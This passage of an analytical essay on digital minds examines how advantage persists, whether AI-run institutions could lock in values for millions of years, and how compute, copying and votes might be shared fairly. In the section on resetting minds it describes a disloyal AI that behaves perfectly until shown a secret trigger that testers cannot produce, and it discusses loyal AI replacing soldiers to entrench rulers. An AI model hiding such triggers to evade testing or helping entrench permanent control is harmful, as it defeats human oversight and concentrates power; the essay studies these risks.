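A lead of three doublings takes 45 years to build in an economy that doubles every 15 years, but only three months in one that doubles every month. Competitors would have to copy the new technology extremely quickly for Hanson's trend to continue. The example exaggerates the danger, though, because a pioneer that needed other people's chips, metals or power would have to share its gains with those suppliers. Trammell and Patel note that most profits from a new technology have historically gone to the owners of whatever is used alongside it. Railways enriched people who shipped goods more than they did railway companies.

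Individual people could also gain an early lead. The first human scans will probably be expensive and, if they resemble the methods now used to map animal brains, will destroy the brain. The first people scanned would therefore probably be rich people close to death, volunteers recruited by laboratories, and outstanding workers whose scans investors would fund. Only the workers would have been chosen for their skill at a job, so many of the first clans might face better competitors once scanning became cheap.

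Fame would give the first clans some protection, because they would have the most time to become the familiar types that Hanson expects people to prefer. But that preference would have to be strong enough to offset any difference in productivity. Against a rival that did 10% more work on the same machine, as in the earlier example, an established clan would survive if its customers would pay about 10% more for somebody they knew. It could do better by spending its early income on training, which would make its temporary lead last.

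A contract would protect an established firm's position only if it promised a share of the total rather than a fixed amount. If the electricity supply doubled every month, a firm with a ten-year contract for an amount equal to 10% of today's supply would have 0.0024% of the supply after one year. A 10% stake in the company that owned all the power stations would still be 10%, as long as the company didn't issue new shares to others. Leases, pensions and loans at fixed interest would shrink to almost nothing beside the rest of the economy. Shareholders would therefore keep their position much better than lenders, tenants or people with savings accounts.

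### How long families have kept their position

Studies of families provide the best evidence on how advantage lasts through upheaval. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run*, compared tax records from Florence in 1427 and 2011. They couldn't trace family trees, so they matched people by surname. In 2011, taxpayers whose surname had ranked at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5% more than those whose surname had ranked at the 10th, and the difference in wealth was more than 10%.

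The result is striking mainly because any difference remains after about 20 generations. A 5% difference is very far from a permanent ruling class, but if each generation had passed on half of its advantage, only a millionth would be left. Barone and Mocetti estimate an elasticity of about 0.04 for earnings, so a surname with twice the earnings in 1427 has about 3% more today. That is what one would expect if each generation passed on about 85% of its advantage. Families that died out or left the city are missing from the data, which may make persistence look stronger than it was.

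In *Persistence through Revolutions*, Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) studied a deliberate attempt to destroy an elite. China's Communist government took land from its owners around 1950, and the Cultural Revolution later closed schools and universities. Using archives, censuses and household surveys, the researchers found that these measures made the population more equal for a time. Yet the grandchildren of the old elite now earn about 16% more than other people and have over 11% more years of schooling. Alesina and colleagues found evidence that families had passed on skills and values, and that networks of relatives had survived.

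Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) reached a similar result for the American South in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*. They compared white households that had been equally rich in 1860 but had different numbers of slaves. Households with more slaves had lost much more wealth by 1870, after emancipation. Their sons had almost caught up with the other households' sons by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. Marriages and connections to other elite families seem to have helped more than inherited skills. The study compares only rich white families with each other, so it doesn't show how the people they had enslaved fared.

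Rudolf cites a history of inequality which concludes that only war, revolution, state collapse and plague have greatly reduced it. The Chinese and American cases suggest that even those reductions may partly reverse within two generations, because families kept something that nobody confiscated. Digital minds would change the value of each thing a family can keep.

| What families kept | Human families in a digital economy | Clans of emulations |
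|---|---|---|
| Property | Becomes the main source of income | Lasts while courts and hosts respect it |
| Skills and habits | Lose most of their market value | Pass to each new copy unchanged |
| Connections | Useful mainly for reaching owners and officials | Strong within the clan from the start |

For human families, this removes the means of recovery that Alesina and colleagues found. Trammell and Patel expect upbringing and genes to stop mattering for income, so a family that spent or lost its capital could almost never regain it. Human fortunes might then be more fragile than those of the old Chinese elite, even though overall inequality would be greater.

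Clans would have the opposite advantage, because a copy starts with all of the original's abilities, while a child inherits only some of a parent's. The 85% per generation in Florence could therefore become nearly 100%. A clan that lost its hardware could rebuild if it had one saved copy, somebody willing to run it and a skill that people would still pay for. But confiscation could also go further than it did in China, where officials could take a landlord's fields but not what he had taught his children at home. A government that controlled the data centres could take a clan's machines and every saved copy.

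## Whether such an order could be made to last

To rule permanently, a government that controlled every data centre would still have to survive what ended or changed earlier governments, such as its leaders' old age, coups and foreign armies. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that future technology would make this possible. The paper mostly discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but much of its argument also applies to emulations.

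### What the argument claims

The argument has three parts, all of which assume that AGI exists. First, people could store a detailed record of almost any values or goals and keep it intact. Second, with enough investment, they could build an institution out of AI systems that would faithfully pursue those goals until something outside stopped it. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

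Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one or that it would be good. They note that making bad values permanent would be a catastrophe, but that many people might welcome permanent protection for basic rights. An institution could also be designed to change only through a chosen process, such as elections.

They consider the arguments about information and disruption solid. They are less sure about intentions, because they can't identify and exclude every way an AI system's goals might drift. They are most confident about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth, since it could simply stagnate. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

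Each part of the argument is meant to remove some of the causes of past instability.

| Cause of past instability | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' intentions become unclear | Nobody can ask the Bible's authors about new technologies | Preserve information: store whole minds that can answer questions |
| Leaders age and die | Successions changed Soviet and Chinese communism | Carry out intentions: use minds that don't age |
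| Supporters turn on the ruler | Military coups | Carry out intentions: replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems |
| Outsiders invade | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | Prevent disruption: leave no rival powers |
| The population rebels | Revolutions | Prevent disruption: keep overwhelming force |
| New technology favours new values | Printing helped Protestantism spread | Prevent disruption: stay dominant until little remains to be invented |

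Removing only one cause of change may do little to make such an order last. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. An immortal ruler can still lose a war, so the argument for a lasting order depends on all of its parts working together.

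### Storing values without errors

Computer memory occasionally fails. Suppose each stored bit, a single 0 or 1, has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between one check and the next. An operator keeps three copies of each bit, compares them at every check, and corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. The result is wrong only if at least two copies flip between checks. There are three possible pairs, and the chance that both copies in a given pair flip is one in a trillion, so the error rate is about three in a trillion. With five copies, at least three must flip, and the rate falls to about one in 100 quadrillion.

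Checking often matters as much as copying. If the operator checked the three copies a thousand times less often, each bit would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping between checks, and the majority would be wrong about three times in a million. A thousand separate checks over the same period would cut the total risk to three in a billion.

An emulation's file is so large that even tiny error rates matter. At 1.3 petabytes, it has about 10^16 bits, so if one bit in a million flipped between checks, three copies would still leave some 31,000 wrong bits after every check. Real memory is much more reliable than that. In an online discussion of their paper, Finnveden and colleagues start from ordinary computer memory's failure rate of about 1.5 flips per 100 billion bits per day and calculate the errors in one petabyte over a billion years with daily checks. With a single copy, each bit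 has only a 0.4% chance of never flipping. Three copies still leave over a million errors, but five give a 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte is intact.

An earthquake could destroy all five copies at once if they were in one building. The calculation therefore puts five copies at each of five sites and assumes that each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, with repairs taking a day. The chance that the five sites never all fail on the same day is then 99.96% over the billion years. This takes 25 petabytes of storage for every petabyte of data.

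A participant in the discussion asked whether a society that used 96% of its storage for backups would lose to less cautious rivals. It might if it backed up everything, but it would only need to back up the minds of a few decision-makers, which are a tiny part of its data. More seriously, the calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a design fault flipped the same bit in every copy once in a billion checks, the error rate would be over 300 times higher than with three independent copies, and adding more copies of the same design wouldn't help.

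### Applying old values to new cases

A rule can be preserved perfectly in a file and still be applied in ways its writers would not have wanted. Suppose the founders of a clan forbid it ever to delete a member. Centuries later, two members want to merge their minds, after which neither original will be running. The wording of the rule has not changed, but the clan still has to decide whether a merger counts as a deletion.

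For such cases, Finnveden and colleagues propose storing minds as well as texts. The clan could run a saved copy of a founder and ask it, or consult an AI system that had discussed borderline cases with the founders at length. But the founder's copy would have to learn what merging is before it could answer, and the explanation might influence its verdict.

They suggest several signs that learning has turned into drift. The new verdict might plainly contradict the original values. A less informed copy, given an accurate summary, might be sure that the better informed one had broken a rule. The verdict might also depend on the order in which the copies heard the arguments. An institution could look for these signs by briefing many copies in different ways, letting them debate, and then taking a majority vote.

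Voting works well against random mistakes but badly against an argument that misleads most of the judges. The table shows how often the majority would be wrong if each judge erred independently.

| Chance that a judge is misled | Majority of 5 judges misled | Majority of 101 judges misled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | practically never |
| 60% | 68% | 98% |

Another participant gave an example of the second kind. In it, a civilisation has permanently adopted the goal of producing happiness, and one of its AI systems finds an argument that a particular design would produce twice as much from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but a reasoning flaw widespread among the civilisation's AI systems leads them to accept it. They start building something that nobody intended, although every copy of the original goal is intact.

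Finnveden and colleagues broadly agree that this could happen to any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values. They expect that an open-minded civilisation that took enough precautions would probably get things right in the end. They think an extremely cautious institution could instead forbid philosophy and limit its AI systems to narrow jobs, but that this would be a bad idea. The participant doubted that even these restrictions would work, because people often have to answer philosophical questions before they can use a new technology safely.

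So the argument shows only that rulers could preserve a goal almost perfectly. They couldn't know in advance what the goal would lead to unless they also stopped people from thinking about it.

### Resetting minds, and what they fail to learn

Minds that do everyday work might drift too, because they learn from experience. Finnveden and colleagues propose resetting them often to a tested saved state, as Shulman suggested for soldiers and police. Minds in jobs that take longer would work under supervision. A researcher who had thought about a problem for years, for example, would need approval for each new design from copies that had spent much less time on it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that such treatment would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were like human ones.

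The drawback is that a reset mind forgets everything it has learned since the save. Suppose an official needs a tenth of a year to catch up on each year of history. An official restored from a state saved ten years earlier would need a year before starting work, and one restored from a state saved a hundred years earlier would need ten years. If the rules also required a reset every five years, the second official would never start work, because each reset would come before it had caught up.

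The institution could update the saved state from time to time, but each update might carry some drift into it. If one update in a thousand changed the institution's values without the tests detecting it, a thousand yearly updates would have only a 37% chance of preserving the original values. For a 99% chance over a million years, the tests could miss a change in no more than about one update in 100 million. A society could avoid most of these updates by making sure that very little changed, but then it might never develop the technology to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

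No series of tests can cover every situation, either. A disloyal mind could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the two prime factors of a particular number. Multiplying two 300-digit primes is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer, so the testers could not produce that signal. They would have to supervise any mind that received unusual information, or inspect its internal workings for disloyal plans. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution willing to spend enough could probably make its AI systems transparent enough for such inspections, though they consider this uncertain.

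An institution that already ruled the world would have an easier task than today's AI developers. It could manage with human-level AI, and it could use slow, expensive methods because it could ban less trustworthy competitors. But it would still need a way to give an AI system the intended goals, and nobody has found one. Emulations would already have human goals, including a concern for themselves that could set copies against one another.

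### Keeping everyone else from ending it

The last part of the argument assumes that the institution is already far stronger than everyone else. Natural disasters would then be a fairly small threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance that natural disasters will cause human extinction or permanent collapse this century. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving them for a million years. Digital minds should do better, since diseases can't infect them, and nuclear power or stored energy could keep them running if dust blocked the Sun for several years.

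People would be the greater danger. The institution would have to stop them from building weapons that could destroy it, and from leaving for places where they could build a rival force. It might also have to suppress ideas that could corrupt its own AI systems. Concentration lets it supervise people with few resources. If loyal copies make up 99% of all minds, assigning one copy to watch each of the remaining minds takes only about 1% of the population.

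The philosopher William MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a ruler might not need watchers. If most new minds are designed, a dictator could have them built to support the regime. Even without a dictator, people who chose the next generation's values might permanently fix the moral views of their own time. Moral progress may depend partly on new people who grow up without those views.

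Finnveden and colleagues are mainly uncertain about computer security. An attack that would do only local damage among many separate systems might bring down the whole order if it depended on a single system.

### One holder, several or many

Concentration helps most at the beginning, because fewer parties have to agree. MacAskill describes how one dominant power could set up a permanent constitution. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, make every military and police machine obey it, and keep copies of the AGI in several places. It would periodically reload the original AGI to check whether the working copies were still faithful. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that all of the other's machines would obey it.

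Whether concentration also helps such an order last depends on what happens when a holder of power turns against it. In the table, each holder has a 90% chance of agreeing to a settlement and, once it is in force, an independent 0.1% chance each year of turning against it. In the last column, the others can bring a rebellious holder back into line within a year if they are in the majority.

| Holders | Chance that all agree | Average duration if any one can end it | Average duration if ending it takes a majority |
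|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 3 | 73% | 330 years | 330,000 years |
| 5 | 59% | 200 years | 100 million years |
| 300 | 1 in 50 trillion | 3 years | far longer than the age of the universe |

The last column applies the same error-correction idea to rulers instead of copies. A single ruler can easily start an order meant to be permanent, but can also end it by changing their mind. Three or five rulers who can restrain one another might keep it going much longer. Hundreds would probably never agree to start one. If all of them had to agree to start it but any one could end it by withdrawing, the order would be hard to create and easy to lose.

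The long durations in the last column depend on holders changing their minds independently. If a new argument or invention had a 0.01% chance each year of changing all their minds at once, no settlement would last more than 10,000 years on average. Copies of one person are especially likely to change their minds together, so three different clans protect a settlement better than three branches of one clan.

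The clans' relative size matters as well. In the earlier example of an alliance of three clans, the largest had 34% of computing power and the other two together had only 20%. The two smaller clans couldn't restrain the largest, so a settlement among the three would be almost as fragile as rule by one clan.

A single ruler could get some of the safety of a group by having several saved copies of itself judge every important decision. The copies would catch a change in one of them, but not a flaw they all had from the start. Outsiders might also hope the ruler would change. MacAskill points out that a dictator could later give up power, but thinks this is less likely because dictators can avoid hearing anyone who disagrees with them.

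If computing power were spread among many small holders who had reached no settlement, nobody could choose what lasted. Finnveden and colleagues accept that competition among many powers could prevent lock-in, though the powers might eventually agree on a common institution or each become stable within its own borders. Even if competition continued, its result might be predictable. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky suggests that it could fill most of the galaxy with the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive minds. Individual rulers would change, but the same kind of mind would stay in power. He contrasts this with a truly dynamic future, which people might have to protect deliberately from both rulers and competition.

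### Hanson's challenge

Karnofsky had earlier imagined a government that controls the virtual world its citizens live in. Whenever the ruler was about to lose power or a forbidden religion to spread, the software would return everyone to an earlier state. He thought such a society could last for billions of years.

Hanson objected in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021) that Karnofsky was treating this world like an afterlife, with no connection to the work that kept it running. In Hanson's economy, the emulations do that work themselves. Erasing them and restoring copies from generations ago would be "crazy expensive", because the old copies would know only how to work in a world that no longer existed. Spies and restrictions on news cost something too, so such a regime would lose to competitors without them.

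Even a small handicap can leave the regime far behind. Suppose a rival's economy doubles every month, while the regime spends a tenth of its output on control and therefore grows a tenth more slowly. The ratio of the rival's economy to the regime's would be 2.3 times its starting value after one year and 64 times after five years.

Hanson does worry about two cases where this competition would be absent. One is a government of the whole civilisation, which would have no outside competitors. The other is a government whose territory is so much easier to defend than to attack that it can ignore competitors. He adds that crowding most emulations into a few big cities would make a world government more likely.

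In reply, Karnofsky said that in either situation he would worry much more about lock-in if rulers could reset digital societies than if they had only today's technology. He also proposed a reset that would restore the minds but keep useful information such as research results. This would reduce the loss, though workers would still have to relearn the new methods.

In his later post, Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point of his argument. He thinks technology could remove most sources of change, including death, generational turnover and natural disasters, but that competition between societies might persist. He suggests it might not persist if whoever first automated research gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, if the major powers divided up the galaxy and promised not to attack one another, or if settlements in space were easy to defend.

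Hanson and Karnofsky therefore agree more than their exchange suggests. Hanson shows that a form of control that slows growth won't survive strong competition, and Karnofsky accepts that competition is the main obstacle. They still disagree about how long competition would last. The growth handicap in the example matters enormously while economies double every month, but it would disappear once they ran out of resources to expand into. A regime that survived until then despite the handicap might be safe if attack was difficult. Kinds of control that barely slow growth could persist even under competition. Hanson gives the example of changing the colour of emulations' virtual wallpaper, but imposing an official religion might slow growth only a little more.

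### Rulers who grow old

Emulations could live forever, but Hanson expects them to become inflexible, which would end their careers after a few subjective centuries. This would affect rulers too. If the limit were three centuries, a clan whose ruler ran at 1,000 times human speed would need a new ruler about every four months. The clan could keep using younger copies of the same person, but each copy would have to learn the job again, and there would be more than three million handovers over a million years.

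Inflexibility might help preserve values. An old mind that no longer changes its opinions would be a poor choice to run a company in a fast-changing market, but it could be a good guardian of a constitution. It also needn't run all the time. A judge who was active for only one subjective day each year would take about 110,000 years to reach three subjective centuries, although it would have to catch up on a year of events each time.

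Ageing is therefore a much greater problem for a ruler with competitors than for one without. The idea that emulations would age this way is a guess, since nobody has observed a human mind that was even two centuries old.

### From a short hold on power to a long one

A ruler wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for only ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, then uses those to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

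Whether such an order could last depends on how its risk of falling changes over time. A government with a 5% chance of falling each decade has only a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. If it instead had a 5% chance of falling in each period, with the first period lasting a decade and each later one twice as long as the one before, it would have a 42% chance of lasting more than a million years, because it would have to survive only 17 periods. It would still fall eventually, but if the risk also halved from each period to the next, it would have about a 90% chance of never falling.

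Karnofsky and Finnveden et al. give a reason to expect some form of lock-in eventually: an open society can become locked in at any time, and the change would be hard to reverse. If the chance of this were 0.1% a year, there would be a 63% chance of it happening within a thousand years, and it would almost certainly happen within ten thousand. The argument fails if the yearly chance keeps falling, or if lock-in that looks permanent turns out not to be.

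MacAskill is more willing than Finnveden and colleagues to say what he thinks is likely. He thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have lasting effects, partly because he expects rapid progress in AI to leave one country or alliance far stronger than the rest. He doesn't think constant change in the past is good evidence that it will continue, and compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison only illustrates a possibility, because a roulette wheel is designed to slow down and nobody knows whether history will settle in the same way.

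His collaborator Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two other essays in the same series, is more cautious. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (April 2026), he wrote that he was "certainly not confident" that the effects of people's actions could last millions of years. He still found this plausible enough to influence priorities, and added that most of the group's work would be worth doing for its effects within our lifetimes.

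### Distance in space

Expansion into space would make a single order harder to supervise. A settlement five light years from the nearest court that interpreted the constitution would wait at least ten years for an answer to a question. If its minds ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would experience that wait as at least 10,000 years. Each settlement would therefore need its own judges, and their interpretations could diverge.

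Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in is possible despite the distance. Every expedition could carry a complete, error-corrected copy of the founding minds and a fixed procedure for settling differences if two settlements later met. An institution that only wanted to survive the end of the Earth could also stay within a few neighbouring solar systems, where messages would take only a few years to arrive. But this again relies on stored values leading to the same decisions in different places.

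Distance could also protect local rulers from one another. MacAskill argues that if attackers can't take a defended star system, whoever receives it first may keep it indefinitely. The original division of space could then matter more than any later competition. A first-come, first-served rule would give the systems to whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would give them to whoever was richest then. He estimates that sending small, very fast probes to every star in the galaxy and to other galaxies would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output, so settlement might begin soon after rapid AI progress.

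Computing power could be spread across many rulers and still be completely concentrated for the minds that depended on it. If a thousand equal star systems each had a different ruler, the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, would be 0.001 for all of them together. Within any one system it would be 1, and a mind that wanted to leave would need its ruler's permission to use the transmitter.

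## Fair shares among minds that can be copied

Compute divided among copies can look equal or concentrated, depending on how the copies are counted. Suppose 1,000 running minds use one unit of compute each. Six hundred are identical copies of one person, and the other 400 are unrelated. If every running mind counts as a holder, the Herfindahl index is 0.001. If the 600 copies count as a single holder, the index is 0.36, as if fewer than three equal holders had everything. Anyone who wants to divide compute fairly therefore has to decide whether to count copies separately or together.

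### Heads or clans

Hanson's blog post *Em Redistribution* says that how well off a clan is can be judged by its members' average income or by its total members, resources and respect. In the example, everyone is equal by the average, but one clan has 600 times as much in total as any other holder.

Hanson expects politics to focus on the average income of a clan's members. Debates about inequality today are mostly about income differences between families within one nation, which he considers one of the smallest kinds of inequality. He writes that in the United States, inequality between families is only a third as large as financial inequality between siblings. Governments almost never take from families with many descendants to give to families with few. Most emulations would earn close to subsistence, so clans would have fairly equal average incomes however much they differed in size,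 and Hanson therefore expects little redistribution between them. Average income is a reasonable guide to how well individuals live, but it doesn't show which clan could outvote or outbid the others.

If transfers based on income included humans, they would flow from humans to emulations, because typical emulations would be poorer than the poorest humans. Hanson expects many humans to pay for a few well-endowed copies, while a small number of very successful humans give rise to huge clans of poor copies. The transfers would then go from the descendants of less successful people to the descendants of more successful people.

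A commenter on Hanson's forecasts doubted that there would be separate minds to count. The commenter argued that an efficient operator would start a piece of a mind when some larger computation needed it and erase it afterwards. Processes would be nested inside larger ones at many levels, with no level more like a person than the others. This objection is serious for designed minds but weaker for emulations, because a copied brain has a boundary that its operator didn't choose, and a tenth of a brain can't do a tenth of a person's job. That boundary would blur only if emulations began to merge.

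*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) examines the problem for the law, which must identify the AI agent that caused a harm before penalising that agent. The paper imagines identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if both are happy whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and hand her own property to Betty before a court can seize it. The law must then treat them as one agent and punish both.

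On this view, the right unit is a group with shared goals. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, that humans would own and AI systems would run. It would hold money and compute in its own name. An AI manager that shared control with systems pursuing other goals could lose the company's compute, so they expect each company to end up run by a group of systems with compatible goals.

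The A-corp is a better unit for penalties than for fair shares. A court might treat a thousand copies devoted to one cause as a single agent, but if those copies can suffer, each is a separate sufferer. And if a government paid a benefit to every A-corp, a clan would have a reason to found more of them.

### Minds that gain more from the same compute

Even agreement on how many minds to count might not settle who should get what. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that some digital minds, which it calls super-beneficiaries, could gain far more welfare than a human from the same resources. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that always gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, would seem obliged to sacrifice everyone to it.

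Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. The simplest is that they may need little energy to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A fast mind could also live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Other routes depend on a particular theory of welfare. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, engineers could build a mind whose only desire is already satisfied, such as a desire that there be at least fourteen stars. If it consists in pleasure, they might make pleasures much stronger than human ones. They would not have to copy evolution, which may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. It may have done so because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while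 no single meal helps it nearly as much.

The conclusion holds if at least one of these routes works and digital minds matter morally. How much it changes depends on the moral view.

| Moral view | Before super-beneficiaries exist | Once they exist |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Create as many as possible | Give them everything, unless humans are still useful to them |
| Strict person-affecting view: only effects on existing people count | No duty to create them, and a duty not to if they would harm existing people | Their interests count too |
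| Asymmetric view: preventing bad lives matters more than creating good ones | Above all, avoid creating miserable ones | Their interests count too |
| Rights-based view | No general duty to create them | People may keep their own property, and nobody may seize it for them |
| Contractarian view: fair terms are those the parties would agree to | Depends on what the parties would accept | Shares depend on bargaining power |

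The problem also arises for people who reject utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom point out that many of them accept equal access to public benefits, equal votes and freedom to reproduce. Together, these principles could transfer most public money and political power to whoever copied themselves fastest.

Some people would reply that benefits matter less when they go to people who are already well off. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell tests Nozick's case by imagining a monster that starts out in immense suffering. Relieving that suffering seems worth many small sacrifices by others. His blog post *Num Nums* (2021) suggests that intuitions about the two monsters differ because people give priority to the worse off.

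How much this protects humans depends on how strong the priority is. Suppose one unit of compute would raise a human's welfare from 10 to 11, or a super-beneficiary's from 1,000,000 to 1,001,000. If we simply add up welfare, the super-beneficiary's gain counts 1,000 times as much as the human's. If moral value rises with the square root of welfare, it still counts about three times as much. If moral value rises with the logarithm of welfare, the human's gain counts about 95 times as much as the super-beneficiary's.

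But giving priority to the worse off protects humans only against large, rich minds. Many copies living at subsistence, each facing deletion after an hour, would be worse off than most humans, so the same principle would strengthen the copies' claim to resources.

Philosophers also disagree about whether identical copies count separately. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes the opposite view, "Ignore-Copies", on which the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined and so can't matter. Under Ignore-Copies, the 600 copies in the opening example would count as one while their experiences were identical, but would begin to count separately as soon as they did different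 work.

Splitting also raises the question of when the extra people begin to exist. On the "multiple occupancy" theory of identity, somebody who will later split into 200 people is already 200 people sharing one body. Briggs and Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, argue that combining this theory with maximising total welfare produces a new utility monster, because a treat given before the split would count 200 times. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, uses splitting against the view that only existing people matter. He argues that such views either face versions of their rivals' problems or turn out not to be very person-affecting. A mind that buys more compute to run faster plainly benefits itself, but if it uses the compute to split in two, it is unclear whether it has benefited itself or created somebody new.

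### The size of mind that yields the most welfare

Mind size is another of Shulman and Bostrom's nine routes, and the one that bears most directly on concentration. They ask whether welfare rises faster or more slowly than the compute needed to build a larger mind. If it rises faster, a fixed stock of compute produces the most welfare when it runs a few giant minds. If it rises more slowly, the compute produces the most welfare when divided among vast numbers of tiny minds, and the world's insects may already have more capacity for welfare than its humans.

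Suppose a mind's welfare is its compute raised to some power, and that 1,000 units of compute are available. A thousand one-unit minds have a total welfare of 1,000 whatever the exponent is. A single mind with all 1,000 units has a welfare of about 32 if the exponent is 0.5, and about 31,600 if it is 1.5. Giving all the compute to one mind instead of a thousand reduces total welfare by about 97% in the first case and multiplies it by about 32 in the second.

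Human-sized minds would be the best choice only if the relationship between a mind's size and its welfare changed at about the size of a human brain. Shulman and Bostrom think this would be a suspicious coincidence, though less so on theories that define welfare by reference to human nature. Even at the right size, a human brain might be a wasteful design. Much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem as aware as sighted people.

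Nobody knows how to measure the power, and it may differ from the returns to size that determine a mind's productivity. Competition could fill the world with minds of the most productive size even if minds of another size would be much happier.

This argument also concerns the size of minds, so even a high power would not justify concentrated ownership. A million human-sized minds have no greater combined capacity for welfare if one clan owns them than if they are independent. A scheduler that maximized only total welfare would break existing people into fragments if the power were low, and delete them to make room for a giant mind if it were high. A person who wants to continue as they are has reason to reject both policies, whatever the total.

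### Limits on copying

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on copying digital minds by imagining humans who could reproduce very quickly. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, a few enthusiasts could soon bankrupt any welfare system, and governments would restrict births. They might require parents to post a bond large enough to support each child, or to obtain one of a fixed number of permits. If such rules would be acceptable for those humans, they may be acceptable for digital minds.

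If hardware costs $10,000 a year, an invented figure, a bond earning 5% would have to be $200,000 to support a copy indefinitely. Such bonds would keep copies out of poverty, but they could increase the largest clans' share, because a rich emulation could afford many of them and a poor one none.

The effect of permits would depend on who received them. In the earlier wage example, a cap of nine million emulations would keep the wage at $20,000, twice the cost of hardware, and make each permit worth $10,000 a year. If one clan received all the permits, it would collect the monopolist's $90 billion a year. Auctioning the permits every year would raise the same amount, which could be shared among everyone.

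Enforcing either rule requires finding illegal copies. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They suggest inspectors that forget what they have seen, as in Shulman's arms-control proposal.

In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among emulations, participants disagreed strongly about limits on copying. One thought unrestricted copying would end with all available matter running copies of a man who really likes himself. Another said any world where he could not copy himself would be hell. A third feared that licences would produce either a majority of copies without rights or an illegal underworld that the government brutally suppressed.

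Punishing illegal copying is also difficult, because the copy has done nothing wrong. One participant proposed transferring all the maker's property and rights to the copy. Others replied that the maker might not care which of the two kept them, and that if somebody made 100 copies before being caught, each copy's share of the property might be too small to live on. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that governments might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them. This would protect elections, but innocent copies would have less say than other minds just like them.

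### Votes divided among copies

Buying an election with copied voters could be very cheap. In the earlier example, hardware for one emulation costs about $27 a day, so a candidate could run a million loyal copies on polling day for about $27 million and delete them in the evening. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of voters.

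A waiting period would stop this trick. One participant in *Ideas wanted* compared it to the 18 years that parents wait before their children can vote. But it would do little against a clan whose copies could earn their own upkeep until they qualified. The law would also have to specify whether the period is measured in calendar time or subjective time, because a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 18 years in less than a week.

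A stronger rule would divide a person's vote among all their copies. The total number of votes would then stay fixed, so copying alone could not change the result. The same rule could divide a person's wealth, though minds with little to divide would soon be unable to pay for hardware.

The main objection to divided votes is that they ignore what happens after copying. A million copies who had spent decades in different jobs and cities would still share one vote, the same as a human who had never been scanned. A few billion humans could permanently outvote trillions of emulations. A millionth of a vote is hardly better than none, and *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) illustrates the wrong of denying someone a vote with Emma, an imagined AI with a humanlike mind. She can't vote, own property or sign contracts, and her developer keeps her from expressing political views in case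 they anger customers.

Dividing votes also doesn't cover minds that were not copied from an original. A company could train a thousand slightly different designs instead of copying one. If each received a full vote, the company could again buy elections, and if none did, every designed mind would be in Emma's position. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, doubt there is a clear answer to how many persons, or votes, a system has if it can duplicate itself at will and merge again.

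Other participants wanted to change what a vote measures. One asked whether an emulation running at ten times human speed should have ten votes, since it would experience a four-year government as 40 years. Another objected that the rich could then buy votes by buying speed. A more radical proposal was to build a leader from memories that citizens contributed, merging duplicates so that copying yourself brought no extra influence. This would reward variety rather than numbers, but a large clan could still gain influence by sending its copies out to collect varied experiences.

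The public may not want to give digital minds the vote. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median respondent expected 50% of citizens to support basic protection from harm for digital minds, but only 30% to support civil rights beyond that.

### Taxes and dividends paid in compute

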